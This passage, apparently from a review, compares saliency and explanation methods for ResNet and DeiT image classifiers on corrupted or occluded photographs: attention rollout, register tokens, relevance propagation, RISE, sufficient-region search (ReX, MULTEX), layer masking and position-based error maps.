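Position $(i,j)$ therefore contributes $\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_{ck}A^k_{ij}$ to the logit. If $F$ comes from this last layer, it replaces every class weight $w_{ck}$ with $1/K$, so the map is the same for every class and doesn't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

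### What Gu and colleagues saw

When corrupted patches covered the main object, DeiT's rollout maps were darker there than on the clean photograph. When the patches lay in the background, the maps still concentrated on the object, although according to the supplement the corruption slightly distracted the attention. ResNet's averaged feature maps looked almost the same as those for the clean photographs.

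This evidence consists of example pictures. DeiT correctly classifies every naturally corrupted image in the paper's opening figure, so the figure can't show whether attention looks different when corruption causes an error. A measurement would be easy to add, because the paired comparison of clean and corrupted patches suggested for gradient maps also works for rollout values.

Damaged patches on the object seem to lose attention, while those in the background seem to gain a little. If DeiT simply discounted damaged patches, both should lose attention. The pattern could arise if corruption makes patches more alike, so that a dog's head stands out less and a plain wall stands out more. Attention would then move towards the average even if DeiT had no mechanism for detecting damage. Reporting the measurement above separately for object and background patches could distinguish the two explanations.

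### Less attention is not the same as no influence

Self-attention multiplies each weight $\alpha_j$ by a value vector $v_j$, which carries the content of token $j$, and adds up the results:

$$o = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

Rollout uses only the attention weights. Suppose one unit of attention to patch A raises the logit for "dog" by 0.1, and one unit of attention to patch B raises it by 2. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, A contributes 0.08 and B contributes 0.4, so B has five times the effect with a quarter of the attention. Similarly, a corrupted patch may receive half its former attention and still do more harm than before if its value vector now supports a wrong class.

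Averaging the heads also hides the fact that some matter more to the prediction than others. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) add in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that rollout can't separate positive from negative contributions, so two contributions that cancel out in the network may both appear important.

They also point out that an image's rollout map is the same for every target class. The damaged husky that a network first labels "malamute" and then "crossword puzzle" has only one rollout map, which can't explain why the label changed. *AtMan* (2023), which explains predictions by changing attention weights and recording the effect, also notes that rollout disregards the output distribution. Replacing the final classification layer with random weights would change the predictions but not the rollout map.

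A more direct test of whether DeiT ignores corrupted patches is to drop their tokens, as Jain and colleagues did with masked patches. If DeiT ignores them, the logits should hardly change. If the prediction improves, the patches were hurting it, and if it gets worse, they still carried useful content. Repeating the test with different fractions of the image corrupted would show how much corruption the claim holds for.

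### Why ResNet's unchanged map is weak evidence

The averaged feature map can stay the same while the evidence reverses. Imagine two filters, one for fur and one for frost, and a dog class that gives them weights of +1 and −1:

| Position on the dog | Fur filter | Frost filter | Average | Weighted sum for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Frosted | 0 | 4 | 2 | −4 |

The average is 2 in both rows, but the position has switched from supporting "dog" to opposing it. An unchanged map therefore doesn't show that ResNet treats a corrupted patch as a normal one.

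Gu and colleagues found that ResNet's averaged feature maps hardly responded to adversarial patches, just as they hardly responded to naturally corrupted ones. But a single adversarial patch fools ResNet50 on 30.6% of photographs, so the network can't be treating such patches as ordinary image content. If the map looks unchanged even then, it can't show how ResNet treats a patch with natural corruption.

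The difference in resolution makes the comparison even less fair. Rollout on DeiT has one value for each 16-pixel patch, which matches the corrupted squares exactly. ResNet50's last convolutional layer has cells 32 pixels wide, so a corrupted 16-pixel patch fills only a quarter of a cell. A map from that layer would probably change less than DeiT's even if both networks reacted equally strongly to the corruption.

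A map can also be stable because it barely depends on the image. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, trained several networks on wafer maps, small images that record which chips on a silicon disc are defective. For a ResNet18 with added attention modules, Grad-CAM drew nearly the same blob in the upper left corner for all nine classes. The rank correlation between its maps and the defective pixels was 0.04, compared with 0.32 for rollout on a small ViT. Averaged feature maps differ from Grad-CAM, but with either method we should check that an unrelated photograph produces a clearly different map before we interpret a small change after corruption.

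### Bright spots on empty background

Rollout has a further problem in many ViTs, because attention can concentrate on patches with almost nothing in them. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that a few patch tokens have vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. In the largest version of DINOv2, a ViT trained without labels, these made up 2.37% of tokens. In a grid of 196 patches, that would be four or five, about as many patches as a small corrupted area would cover in an experiment. These tokens appear mainly where a patch resembles its neighbours, as in a plain background.

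Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict information about an image from a single token. The classifiers identified a token's position in the image 41.7% of the time for ordinary tokens, but only 22.8% of the time for high-norm tokens. On a set of aircraft photographs, however, they identified the aircraft 79.1% of the time from a high-norm token and 17.1% of the time from an ordinary one. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network discards the content of uninformative patches and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image. A bright spot in the sky therefore does not necessarily mean that the network used the sky as evidence.

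Such tokens are likely to appear inside a flat occluder or a heavily blurred region, because neighbouring patches there look alike. A rollout map might then highlight a black rectangle even though the network takes no information from it. Strong pixel noise could have the opposite effect, since it makes neighbouring patches differ. Darcet and colleagues did not vary the corruption, so their measurements don't settle either prediction.

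It is also unclear whether the DeiT networks in Gu and colleagues' study have such tokens. Darcet and colleagues found them only in the three largest of the six DINOv2 sizes. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) also found them in small models, including the small version of DeiT-III, which uses a later training recipe than DeiT. We therefore can't rule them out just because a network is small. Looking for long vectors isn't enough either, because in one DINOv2 model Baxevanakis and colleagues saw bright artefacts in the attention map at tokens whose vectors had normal lengths.

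### Registers, with and without retraining

To remove these artefacts, Darcet and colleagues add registers, extra tokens that belong to no patch and that the network can use for storage. The network learns the registers' starting values during training and discards the registers at the output. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts, though they used four in their main experiments. With registers, DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 84.3% to 84.8%. On one set of photographs, a method that finds objects from DINOv2's features scored 55.4 with registers, up from 35.3. With OpenCLIP, a model trained on images and captions, the same score fell from 38.8 to 37.1, so removing the artefacts does not always help to locate objects.

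Retraining a large ViT to get cleaner maps takes a lot of compute. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers*, avoid most of it by adding registers to a copy of an existing network and training the copy to imitate the unmodified original. This training needs no labelled images.

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that requires no training. In one OpenCLIP model, Jiang and colleagues traced the high-norm tokens to fewer than ten neurons in a single layer. Their method adds an empty token to the input, copies the highest activation of each responsible neuron to that token, and sets the neuron to zero at all other positions. This moves the high norms from the image tokens to the extra token. DINOv2's accuracy stayed at 86.3%. When they silenced the neurons in OpenCLIP without providing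 a new place for the activations, ImageNet accuracy fell by about 20%. The model evidently needs the stored information, but the information doesn't have to stay in the image tokens.

The same technique gives an example of a patch that receives high attention even though the model doesn't use its content. In a typographic attack, misleading text in the image causes the wrong prediction. Jiang and colleagues moved the high-norm tokens onto the text, which improved robustness to the attack by 43%. These tokens attract strong attention but lose the content of their own patches, so an attention map would presumably be brightest over the text when the text had lost its influence.

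Anyone who uses rollout on a damaged image should therefore look at the clean image's map first. We can learn little about the damage from bright background spots that appear in both maps. Moving them into an extra token makes the map cleaner, but the map then reflects the edited network, so we should check that this network makes the same predictions as the original on the damaged images.

### Relevance for a chosen class

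Chefer and colleagues replace the attention weights in rollout with a quantity that depends on the target class. They assign a relevance of 1 to that class and 0 to all others, then pass the relevance back through the network. Each layer divides the relevance among its inputs according to their contributions, keeping the total the same.

Skip connections make this division unstable, because two large contributions can nearly cancel. If they are 101 and −100, the total is 1, but the individual values are enormous. Chefer and colleagues rescale the two sides by the sizes of their sums, which turns them into about 0.502 and 0.498. For each attention block $b$, they then multiply the relevance $R^{(b)}$ by the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention weights, keep the positive values and average over the heads:

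$$\bar{A}^{(b)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)})^+\big]$$

The remaining steps are the same as in rollout. They multiply the matrices through the layers and read the class token's row.

The gradient brings back some of the information that rollout omits. Since $o = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$, the derivative of the class score with respect to $\alpha_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial \alpha_j} = v_j^\top \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial o}$$

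which includes the value vector. In the dog example, the derivatives are 0.1 for patch A and 2 for patch B. If we use the attention weights as a simple stand-in for relevance, the products are 0.08 and 0.4, so B now ranks above A. For the class "lamp", the derivatives and therefore the map would be different.

Keeping only positive values hides the difference between patches the network ignores and patches that lower the target class's score, because both get a value of zero. If frost on a dog's head lowers the "dog" score, the head can look as dark on the map as if the frost had no effect. A second map for the wrongly predicted class helps, since the frost may appear there as positive evidence.

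Chefer and colleagues report a clear advantage over earlier methods. Their image benchmarks measure how closely the maps match object outlines and the effect of removing patches in order of relevance. Like other deletion tests, the removal test starts from undamaged photographs. According to the review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), the same researchers later extended the method to transformers that process two kinds of input, such as images and text.

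Of the later methods, AttnLRP and the Grad-CAM++ variant with LibraGrad's correction have been tested on corrupted images in Repetto and colleagues' medical study, but only for stability.

### One measure for both kinds of network

To compare ResNet with DeiT, we need a map that means the same thing on both. Rollout and Chefer and colleagues' method both multiply attention matrices, so neither has a direct counterpart on a ResNet. Rollout also doesn't work on all transformers. Jia and colleagues could not apply it to Swin, which has no class token.

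We can average features on both networks, but the average is of little use on a ViT because layer normalisation makes the entries of each token's vector average zero before the layer's learned scaling and shift. We could use the length of each vector instead, but high-norm tokens would then dominate the map in many ViTs. DeiT's final patch vectors also have no effect on the prediction, whereas ResNet's classifier uses every position of the last feature maps.

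| Map | Same measure on ResNet and DeiT? | Depends on the target class? | Evidence on damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | No | No | Example pictures with corrupted patches; stability under mild changes |
| Averaged feature map | No | No | Example pictures with corrupted patches |
| Chefer and colleagues' relevance | No | Yes | Patch removal that starts from ordinary photographs |
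| AttnLRP | Not tested as one | Yes | Stability under whole-image corruption |

Jia and colleagues call Grad-CAM on a CNN and rollout on a transformer "not directly commensurable", so they compare them by deletion tests. When they deleted pixels by setting them to zero, rollout on the ViT had an area under the curve of 0.22, while Grad-CAM on the other networks scored between 0.44 and 0.54 (lower is better). When they blurred the pixels, the ViT scored 0.69 and ResNet18 scored 0.56, so ResNet18 now did better. Their stability test used rotations of up to 15 degrees, shifts of 3 pixels and faint noise, which are much milder than the damage that led Gu and colleagues to abandon gradients.

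They then used one method, RISE, on all four networks. RISE covers an image with thousands of random masks, records the target class's probability each time, and averages the masks using these probabilities as weights. It needs no access to the network's internals, so it works the same way on a CNN and a transformer. On the wafer maps, the four deletion scores were now closer together, between 0.09 and 0.13, which suggests that most of the earlier gap came from the saliency maps rather than the networks.

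On photographs of industrial products, however, the RISE scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.94. Jia and colleagues used Grad-CAM on three networks, and it did better than RISE on all three. RISE also relies on masked images, so missingness bias may distort a ResNet's map more than a ViT's.

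## Explaining a partly hidden object by masking and testing

RISE condenses thousands of masked runs into a heatmap, but someone still has to decide how bright a pixel must be to matter. A more direct test is to show the network only part of the photograph and check whether it gives the same label. If it does, the visible pixels form a sufficient region. Checking a region takes a single run of the network and no derivatives, so gradient noise can't affect the result. For a cyclist behind a parked van, a sufficient region might be a wheel to the left of the van and a helmet above it.

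Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021), in *Explanations for Occluded Images*, developed a masking and testing method for partly hidden objects. They point out that researchers had tested earlier methods on ImageNet photographs, where the object is clearly visible and the explanation is usually one connected area. When a passer-by or dirt on the lens covers the middle of the object, the evidence may be in separate areas.

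### Responsibility in a four-part image

Hiding one part at a time is not enough to find out which parts matter. If either wheel is enough for the label "bicycle", hiding the front wheel changes nothing and neither does hiding the rear one, so both look irrelevant. Chockler and colleagues therefore allow other parts to disappear first. In their definition, a part $p$ is a cause of the label if there is a set $W$ of other parts such that

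- hiding $W$, or any subset of it, leaves the label unchanged, and
- hiding $W$ and $p$ together changes the label.

The responsibility of $p$ is then

$$r(p) = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the number of parts in the smallest such set. A part that changes the label when we hide it alone has $k = 0$ and a responsibility of 1. If no such set exists, the responsibility is 0.

Suppose the four quarters of a photograph show a dog's head, its front legs, its tail and a post that covers the rest of the dog. The network labels the photograph "dog" if it detects the head, or if it detects both the legs and the tail. Hiding only the head doesn't change the label, because the legs and tail remain. If we hide the legs first, the label stays the same, but then hiding the head changes it. We had to hide one other part first, so $k = 1$ and the head has a responsibility of 1/2. The legs and the tail also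 get 1/2, because once the head is hidden, hiding either one changes the label. Hiding the post never changes the label, so its responsibility is 0.

The head and the legs have the same responsibility, even though the head is enough by itself and the legs are not. The successor paper, *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026, first released in 2024), defines responsibility differently. A part's responsibility is 1 divided by the number of parts in the smallest sufficient region that contains it, counting only regions in which every part is needed. The table compares the two definitions for three imaginary networks, with values in the order head, legs, tail.

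| The network answers "dog" if it sees | 2021 definition | 2026 definition |
|---|---|---|
| The head and the legs together | 1, 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| The head or the legs | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| The head, or the legs and tail together | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |

The first two rows swap their values. The older definition measures how much the label depends on a part, and the newer one measures how close the part comes to being enough to produce the label by itself. Responsibility values from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

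The pseudo-code in both papers omits the condition that hiding the part must change the label. Taken literally, it would give every part a responsibility of 1, because the unmasked image already meets the remaining conditions. The definitions in the text are a better guide for reimplementing the method.

### From four rectangles to a few pixels

An image of 50,176 pixels has too many combinations of hidden pixels to test them all. The 2021 method starts with four rectangles chosen at random and runs the network on all 15 combinations in which at least one of them is hidden. It then splits each rectangle with a responsibility above zero into four smaller ones and repeats the procedure. It stops when a rectangle's height or width falls below a tenth of the image's, or when all four have the same responsibility. The second case can arise when the object sits in the centre and each quarter contains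 an equally important piece of it. The method then needs different starting rectangles.

Refinement is harder when the network needs two rectangles together to produce the original label. If we hide one while splitting the other, the network never produces that label, so we can't tell which pieces matter. ReX, the tool from the successor paper, keeps one rectangle fully visible while it splits the other, then swaps their roles.

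A single start gives a coarse map whose borders depend on chance. The 2021 method therefore uses 50 starts and spreads the responsibility $R(P)$ of each final rectangle $P$ evenly over its pixels:

$$r_p = \sum_{\text{starts}} \frac{R(P)}{|P|}, \qquad p \in P$$

A rectangle with a responsibility of 1 adds 0.0025 to each of its pixels if it contains 400 pixels, but only 0.00025 if it contains 4,000. Pixels that repeatedly fall inside small rectangles with high responsibility get the highest scores.

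In the last step, the method hides the whole image and reveals pixels in order of their score until the original label returns. This procedure is greedy, meaning that it never removes a pixel that later ones have made unnecessary, so the revealed region can be larger than it needs to be. On images of 4 by 4 pixels, where an exact calculation is possible, the result was optimal in more than 96% of cases, but this is weak evidence of how well the method works on photographs with thousands of times as many pixels.

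The search also assumes that the most important pixels lie in the most important rectangles. Chockler and colleagues report no exceptions in practice, though they acknowledge in their follow-up paper that adversarial images could violate this assumption.

### Occluders in known places

To test the method, Chockler and colleagues created a benchmark called Photo Bombing by covering parts of the objects in ImageNet photographs and recording which pixels they had covered. They argue that a good explanation should not include the covered pixels, and more than 60% of their sufficient regions included none. They report a 20% lead over RISE, the second-best method, which puts RISE at about 40% if they mean percentage points and about 50% if they mean a relative difference. They also compared their method with integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and DeepCover, an older method by some of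 the same researchers, among others, but not with Grad-CAM or LIME.

One sentence in the published paper contradicts this result by stating that the new method's regions overlap the occluders more than RISE's do. In the first version, *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021) report the higher overlap for DeepCover, which fits the other numbers.

The evaluation also used photographs with real occlusions and a network built to recognise partly hidden objects. The new method's regions covered less than 13% of the image on average, compared with 37.8% for DeepCover. Nobody had marked the occluders in these photographs, so the regions could be compared only by size.

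The advantage largely disappears when nothing hides the object. In another test, Chockler and colleagues pasted a red panda into photographs and counted how often each method's region matched it. A region matched if its overlap with the panda was more than half of their combined area. According to the first version of their paper, DeepCover succeeded in 76.7% of cases, the new method in 72.3% and RISE in 55.8%.

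In the successor paper, Chockler and colleagues added Grad-CAM and LIME to the comparison and used a new Photo Bombing set, with black occluders placed so that the predicted label stays the same. For each method, they revealed pixels in order of saliency until the label returned, which gave a sufficient region for each map. Each cell lists the region's average size as a share of the image, then the share of the region outside the occluder.

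| Method | ResNet50 | ViT-B/32 | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.0% / 97% | 14.0% / 96% | 3.0% / 97% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.6% / 85% | 60.3% / 92% | 4.3% / 87% |
| LIME | 5.1% / 89% | 17.5% / 89% | 5.1% / 89% |
| RISE | 7.9% / 88% | 28.0% / 89% | 6.3% / 90% |
| Integrated gradients | 41.8% / 88% | 46.0% / 89% | 31.4% / 88% |
| KernelSHAP | 66.0% / 92% | 51.7% / 92% | 38.3% / 92% |

The second numbers are all high, so we have to compare them with chance. If pixels are chosen at random, the share that falls outside the occluder will on average equal the unoccluded share of the image. KernelSHAP, a relative of LIME, gives a good estimate of this share because it ordered pixels about as well as chance would. Its insertion and deletion scores were almost equal (0.25 and 0.26 on ResNet50), as they would be for random pixels. Its second number was 92% on all three networks, which suggests that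 the occluders cover about 8% of the image.

Compared with the 92% baseline for random pixels, only ReX avoids the occluder on all three networks. LIME, RISE and integrated gradients include more of it than random pixels would, and so does Grad-CAM on the two CNNs. This is plausible if the occluders lie on the object, where these maps are brightest. Grad-CAM also spreads heatmap colour from the surroundings into a hidden area when it enlarges its coarse grid.

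ReX's small regions are less surprising because, unlike the other methods, it searches for small regions. Its insertion score on these photographs was lower than LIME's for both ViT-B/32 (0.69 vs. 0.74) and ConvNeXt (0.85 vs. 0.86).

The benchmark may also be too easy. If a method hides pixels by painting them black, hiding a black occluder changes nothing, so the occluder gets no responsibility even if the network relies on it. Integrated gradients with a black baseline also gives black pixels no attribution. When Chockler and colleagues varied the masking colour from black to white in the 2021 study, the average overlap with the occluders changed by less than 4%. A large effect is therefore unlikely for the older set of photographs, but still possible for the newer one.

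A more basic assumption is that the network does not use the occluder. This is reasonable in the successor paper, because the label is the same with and without the occluder. But the paper leaves out photographs in which the occluder changes the label, and these are the ones people most need explained. In the toaster sticker example, the correct sufficient region for "toaster" has to include the sticker. Methods score well on Photo Bombing by avoiding an irrelevant occluder, so their scores don't measure whether they would find a harmful one.

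### Several regions, each enough on its own

Many photographs contain more than one sufficient region. The successor paper finds that in a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it, the rear tyre alone is enough for ResNet50 to classify the image as a bus. The front tyre together with a tiny piece of the rear one is also enough. A photograph of a starfish has four separate sufficient regions.

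*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023, since revised) presents MULTEX, a tool that searches for such regions. It starts from ReX's responsibility map and shows the network only the pixels inside a small circle at a random position. If the label doesn't return, MULTEX enlarges the circle, and if that fails too, it moves the circle towards higher responsibility. Once the label returns, MULTEX removes unnecessary pixels. It repeats the search and keeps a set of regions that overlap no more than the user allows.

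MULTEX found at least two non-overlapping regions in 92% of 3,923 ImageNet photographs for ResNet50. The share fell to 48% when each region also had to retain at least 90% of the network's original confidence. MULTEX rarely found more than six regions.

Some of the additional regions reveal errors. ResNet50 correctly labels one photograph of a tennis player "racket", and two of the sufficient regions contain part of the racket. A third contains only part of the player's shorts, yet the network's confidence in the label is slightly higher for this region (0.25) than for the other two (about 0.23). A method that returned only the first region would have missed this.

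A network can give a partly hidden object the same label by using another region that is still visible. If the van covers the front wheel and the network now relies on the helmet, a faithful explanation has to highlight the helmet instead of the wheel. Explanations of two networks may also highlight different regions of the same photograph, even though either region would be enough for both networks. We therefore need to compare sets of regions, or test one network's region on the other.

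No search can promise a complete set. For an image with $n$ parts, the number of minimal sufficient regions can be as high as

$$\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}$$

If a network needs any two of an image's four quarters, there are six minimal sufficient regions, meaning regions that are enough for the network but would not be if any part were removed. On a grid of 7 by 7 cells, there can be up to about 63 trillion. Because there can be so many, a search that finds no such region on the occluder is only weak evidence that none exists.

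### Adding up parts or choosing between them

We can also use the number and size of sufficient regions to study how a network combines evidence. A network may add up many weak clues, or it may need only one of several strong ones. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Fuxin, 2024) uses these measures to compare architectures across a whole data set.

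Their first technique, sub-explanation counting, builds on structured attention graphs (SAG), an earlier method that divides the image into 7 by 7 cells. There are $2^{49}$ combinations of cells, too many to test, so SAG uses a beam search, which extends only the most promising combinations at each step. With a beam of five single cells, for example, finding the best second cell takes at most 5 × 48 = 240 model runs. By default, a combination is sufficient if the target class keeps 90% of the confidence it had on the full image. The technique then removes cells from a sufficient combination and counts the sub-explanations, which are the smaller combinations that still support the class with fairly high confidence.

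Two hypothetical networks process an image with four informative cells. One, the adding network, gains a quarter of its full confidence from each visible cell. The other, the choosing network, reaches 95% of its full confidence as soon as any one of the four is visible.

| | Adding network | Choosing network |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal regions with at least 90% of full confidence | 1 (all four cells) | 4 (one cell each) |
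| Smaller combinations with at least 50% | 10 | 0 |

The adding network has one large sufficient region with ten sub-explanations: four groups of three cells and six pairs. Jiang, Khorram and Fuxin call this behaviour compositional. The choosing network has several small regions that do not break down further, which they call disjunctive. They found that transformers and ConvNeXt were more compositional and older CNNs more disjunctive. Transformers trained by distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another, behaved more like the older CNNs.

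They traced part of the difference to normalisation. Batch normalisation, which ResNets use, made networks less compositional, while layer and group normalisation made them more compositional. So a difference between a ResNet and a ViT does not necessarily come from self-attention.

Compositional networks may cope well with occlusion. The adding network loses confidence with every hidden cell, but its label changes only when another class overtakes the correct one. Gu and colleagues found DeiT more robust to naturally corrupted patches than ResNet, which would be hard to explain if networks that lose confidence gradually also lost the correct label early.

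Chockler and colleagues object in the MULTEX paper that SAG's criterion is too loose and can produce thousands of explanations for one image. SAG accepts a region if confidence in the target class is high enough, even if another class scores higher. On ImageNet, the original label still scored highest for 94% of SAG's regions with the default threshold, but for only 2% with a threshold close to zero. The objection is convincing when thousands of combinations are presented as separate reasons for the label, but weaker against sub-explanation counts, which describe how gradually confidence falls as cells disappear. Those counts still depend on the chosen threshold.

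The results also differ for ConvNeXt, which Jiang, Khorram and Fuxin group with the transformers. The MULTEX experiments suggest that it behaves like ResNet50 and that both differ clearly from ViT-B/32. The sizes in the Photo Bombing table fit the MULTEX grouping, at 3% for both CNNs and 14% for ViT-B/32. But some of this difference may come from how the masks fit the ViT's patches, which are 32 by 32 pixels, while ReX can hide much smaller areas. A region made of small scattered pieces leaves many patches partly masked, so ReX may have to reveal more of the image.

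The second technique, cross-testing, shows one network the regions that matter to another. If DeiT recognises the dog from ResNet's region, the region contains evidence that both can use. If it does not, the two may rely on different features, or DeiT may need a larger area. A fair cross-test therefore also shows DeiT its own region and a random region, both the same size as ResNet's. Jain and colleagues used a similar design when they removed patches according to another network's LIME map. On damaged photographs, cross-testing could show whether ResNet and DeiT recognise an object from the same intact parts, without needing a saliency map that means the same thing for both. No published study appears to have used it for that purpose.

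### Sufficient against which background?

All these methods feed the network masked images. If the region kept covers 3% of a photograph, the fill replaces the other 97%, which is far more than is hidden in most occluded photographs. Missingness bias could therefore affect the result, and a region can be called sufficient only for the particular fill used.

The fill biases ResNet-50 toward labels such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle". If a few visible pixels are still enough for the network to label an image "dog", the region very probably contains evidence for a dog. Its size is less trustworthy, because extra pixels may have been needed to overcome the bias. For a photograph that the network labels "maze", a handful of pixels may be enough because the fill also favors that label. If the fully masked image already gets the same label, the sufficient region is empty by definition.

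The 2021 check with different masking colours only partly answers the objection, because it measured the average overlap with the occluder, which can stay constant while the highlighted regions move. ResNet-50's LIME maps moved when Jain and colleagues changed the fill.

It is better to stop the network from processing the hidden area. In a transformer, we can do this by dropping the tokens of hidden patches, though we can only drop whole patches. Jain and colleagues found that dropping tokens greatly reduces the bias. A CNN needs a different solution because it has no tokens and its filters require a complete grid.

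### Layer masking in a CNN

That solution is layer masking, which Balasubramanian and Feizi used to separate lost content from the effect of the fill. Let $x$ be a layer's input and $m$ a mask that is 1 where a position is visible and 0 where it is hidden. For a layer $g$ with filters $k$ cells wide, the masked version is

$$(x, m) \;\mapsto\; \big(g(\mathrm{Pad}_k(x, m)),\; \mathrm{MaxPool}_k(m)\big)$$

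$\mathrm{Pad}_k$ softens the edge of the hidden region. It fills hidden cells inwards from the edge, one cell at a time, until the filled strip is $k$ cells wide, and the remaining hidden cells are zero. Max pooling marks an output cell as visible if at least one cell under the filter was visible. Where two branches of a ResNet meet, a cell stays visible only if it is visible in both.

Before the final classification, the network averages the activations over all positions, and the zeros in hidden cells would lower that average. Layer masking corrects this by dividing the average activation by the average of the mask. If 20 of 49 cells are visible and have a mean activation of 2, the ordinary average is about 0.82, and dividing it by 20/49 gives 2 again.

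To compare fills, Balasubramanian and Feizi removed more and more of the image in random order and averaged ResNet-50's accuracy over all the amounts removed. They used square patches and irregular segments, made with the SLIC algorithm, that follow colours and edges in the photograph.

| Way of hiding | 16-pixel squares | Irregular segments |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 18% | 35% |
| Grey | 24% | 42% |
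| Layer masking | 58% | 54% |

Accuracy with black squares is about half that with black irregular segments. With layer masking, the shape makes little difference, as we would expect if the network no longer classifies the squares as a crossword. DeiT is still more robust than ResNet-50 with layer masking, so the fill does not explain all of the transformer's advantage.

The outline of a hidden area can also reveal what the object is. A mask that exactly covers a pair of sunglasses still has the shape of sunglasses. To measure this leak, Balasubramanian and Feizi cut each object-shaped mask into four pieces and moved the pieces to the opposite corners, which hides an equal area but destroys the outline. If the network uses the outline, its accuracy with the intact mask stays too high. Layer masking gave the lowest average accuracy with intact masks and the highest with scrambled ones, so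 it leaked the least. The colour of black masks also caused errors, such as the network classifying a prairie grouse as a black grouse.

Training on images with grey patches is a simpler remedy, and it made ResNet-50 much more robust to grey and black masks. But the retrained network still used the outline for classes such as sunglasses.

Layer masking also improved LIME. On 512 photographs, Balasubramanian and Feizi removed the 20 patches that each LIME map ranked highest and measured the model's remaining accuracy, which falls further when the removed patches are more important. Accuracy was 70% for maps made with black masks, 61% with grey and 33% with layer masking. They painted the removed patches grey, which should have favoured the grey maps, so layer masking's lead is more convincing. The layer masking maps also matched object outlines better, though that measures only how plausible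 they look.

These results depend on the padding rule. Averaged over all shapes and orders of removal, accuracy was 56% for layer masking, 45% for layer masking with zeros in the edge strip, and 44% for plain grey masks. Most of the gain comes from filling the edge with neighbouring values, which was a design choice. Layer masking also changes the network's calculation, so the results describe the network combined with the padding rule.

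If we know where the occluder is, we can use layer masking to adapt the token-dropping test suggested for DeiT to a ResNet. We compare the class scores with and without the van or the sticker, so we need neither a heatmap nor the original photograph. Nobody seems to have combined ReX or MULTEX with layer masking or token dropping on occluded photographs, so we don't know how much this would change the regions they identify.

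### The cost in network runs

A vanilla gradient needs one forward and one backward pass. The 2021 method needs 15 forward passes for the first four rectangles and up to 60 more if it splits all four again. With 50 starts, two levels of refinement can take 3,750 passes, plus those for revealing pixels at the end. For $s$ rectangles per split, $n$ pixels and $N$ starts, the number of passes grows at most in proportion to

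$$2^s\, n\, N$$

which is linear in the size of the image but exponential in $s$. This is one reason to split each rectangle into only four. The 15 masked images usually fit into a single batch, and different starts can run in parallel.

ReX saves time by using 20 starts and refining only the smallest combination that still gives the label. On one graphics processor, ReX and LIME each took about 4 seconds to produce a map, RISE took 10, and Grad-CAM was almost instantaneous. Finding the sufficient region brought the total to about 6 seconds for ReX and 4 for Grad-CAM. This step took longer for Grad-CAM because its ranking was less precise. MULTEX took 15 seconds on average to find several regions.

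Six seconds is an acceptable wait when explaining a single disputed prediction. Comparing two networks on 1,000 photographs, with five different fractions of each image corrupted, requires finding 10,000 regions, which would take about 17 hours with ReX and 42 hours with MULTEX.

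## Comparing models without a saliency map

To find out which of two networks handles damage better, we can damage many images in a controlled way and plot how often each network fails, or how far its internal values move. This is faster than searching for sufficient regions in thousands of photographs, which is also the first step in cross-testing one network on another's regions. The plots don't explain individual predictions, but many of them need only the predicted labels, so the same measure works for a ResNet and a DeiT.

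### Errors by the position of the damage

A position error map shows how often a network fails for each position of a damaged patch in the image. To make one, we put the patch at one position, run many photographs through the network, record the fooling rate, and repeat this for all 196 positions. The result looks like a heatmap, but each cell contains the fooling rate over many photographs.

Gu and colleagues made such maps with adversarial patches. On ResNet18 and ResNet50, the errors clustered at the centre, while on DeiT-tiny and DeiT-small the fooling rate was similar at every position. To test whether the ResNet result arose because most ImageNet photographs have their main object in the centre, they attacked a ResNet on photographs with the object in a corner. The errors still clustered at the centre. DeiT's fooling rate stayed similar across positions when the object was exactly in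 the centre.

The difference therefore seems to come from the architectures. Gu and colleagues suggest that a central pixel can affect more of a ResNet's neurons than a corner pixel can. For example, in a 3 by 3 convolution that moves one pixel at a time, a corner pixel falls within four windows and a central pixel within nine. Self-attention gives central patches no such advantage in DeiT.

We can't assume the same pattern for frost or blur. The attack optimises the patch for each image and position, so the map shows how much harm an attacker can do from each position. Natural corruption does much of its harm by destroying the content it covers, so its errors might cluster at the centre on DeiT too, where most objects are. Gu and colleagues did not plot errors from natural corruption by position.

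The same plot for natural corruption would be a useful test, but it needs larger patches because one naturally corrupted 16-pixel patch rarely changes the label. A 64-by-64-pixel square covers 8% of the image and has 121 possible positions if we move it in steps of 16 pixels. With 1,000 photographs, a fooling rate of 5% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points at each position, which is precise enough to detect a clear cluster. We should keep the severity fixed, plot each corruption type separately and repeat the test on photographs with off-centre objects.

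The squares should also be shifted by half a patch in a second run, because alignment with DeiT's input grid matters. When Gu and colleagues placed an adversarial patch at random without aligning it to the grid, its fooling rate on DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to 47.9%.

When the corrupted square is large, plotting results by its position can't show whether damage to the centre is especially harmful. A square of 160 by 160 pixels, which is 51% of the image, covers the central 96 by 96 pixels wherever we put it. We can instead corrupt everything except one small square and plot how often the network keeps its label for each position of the clean square. This would show where each network can still use intact content.

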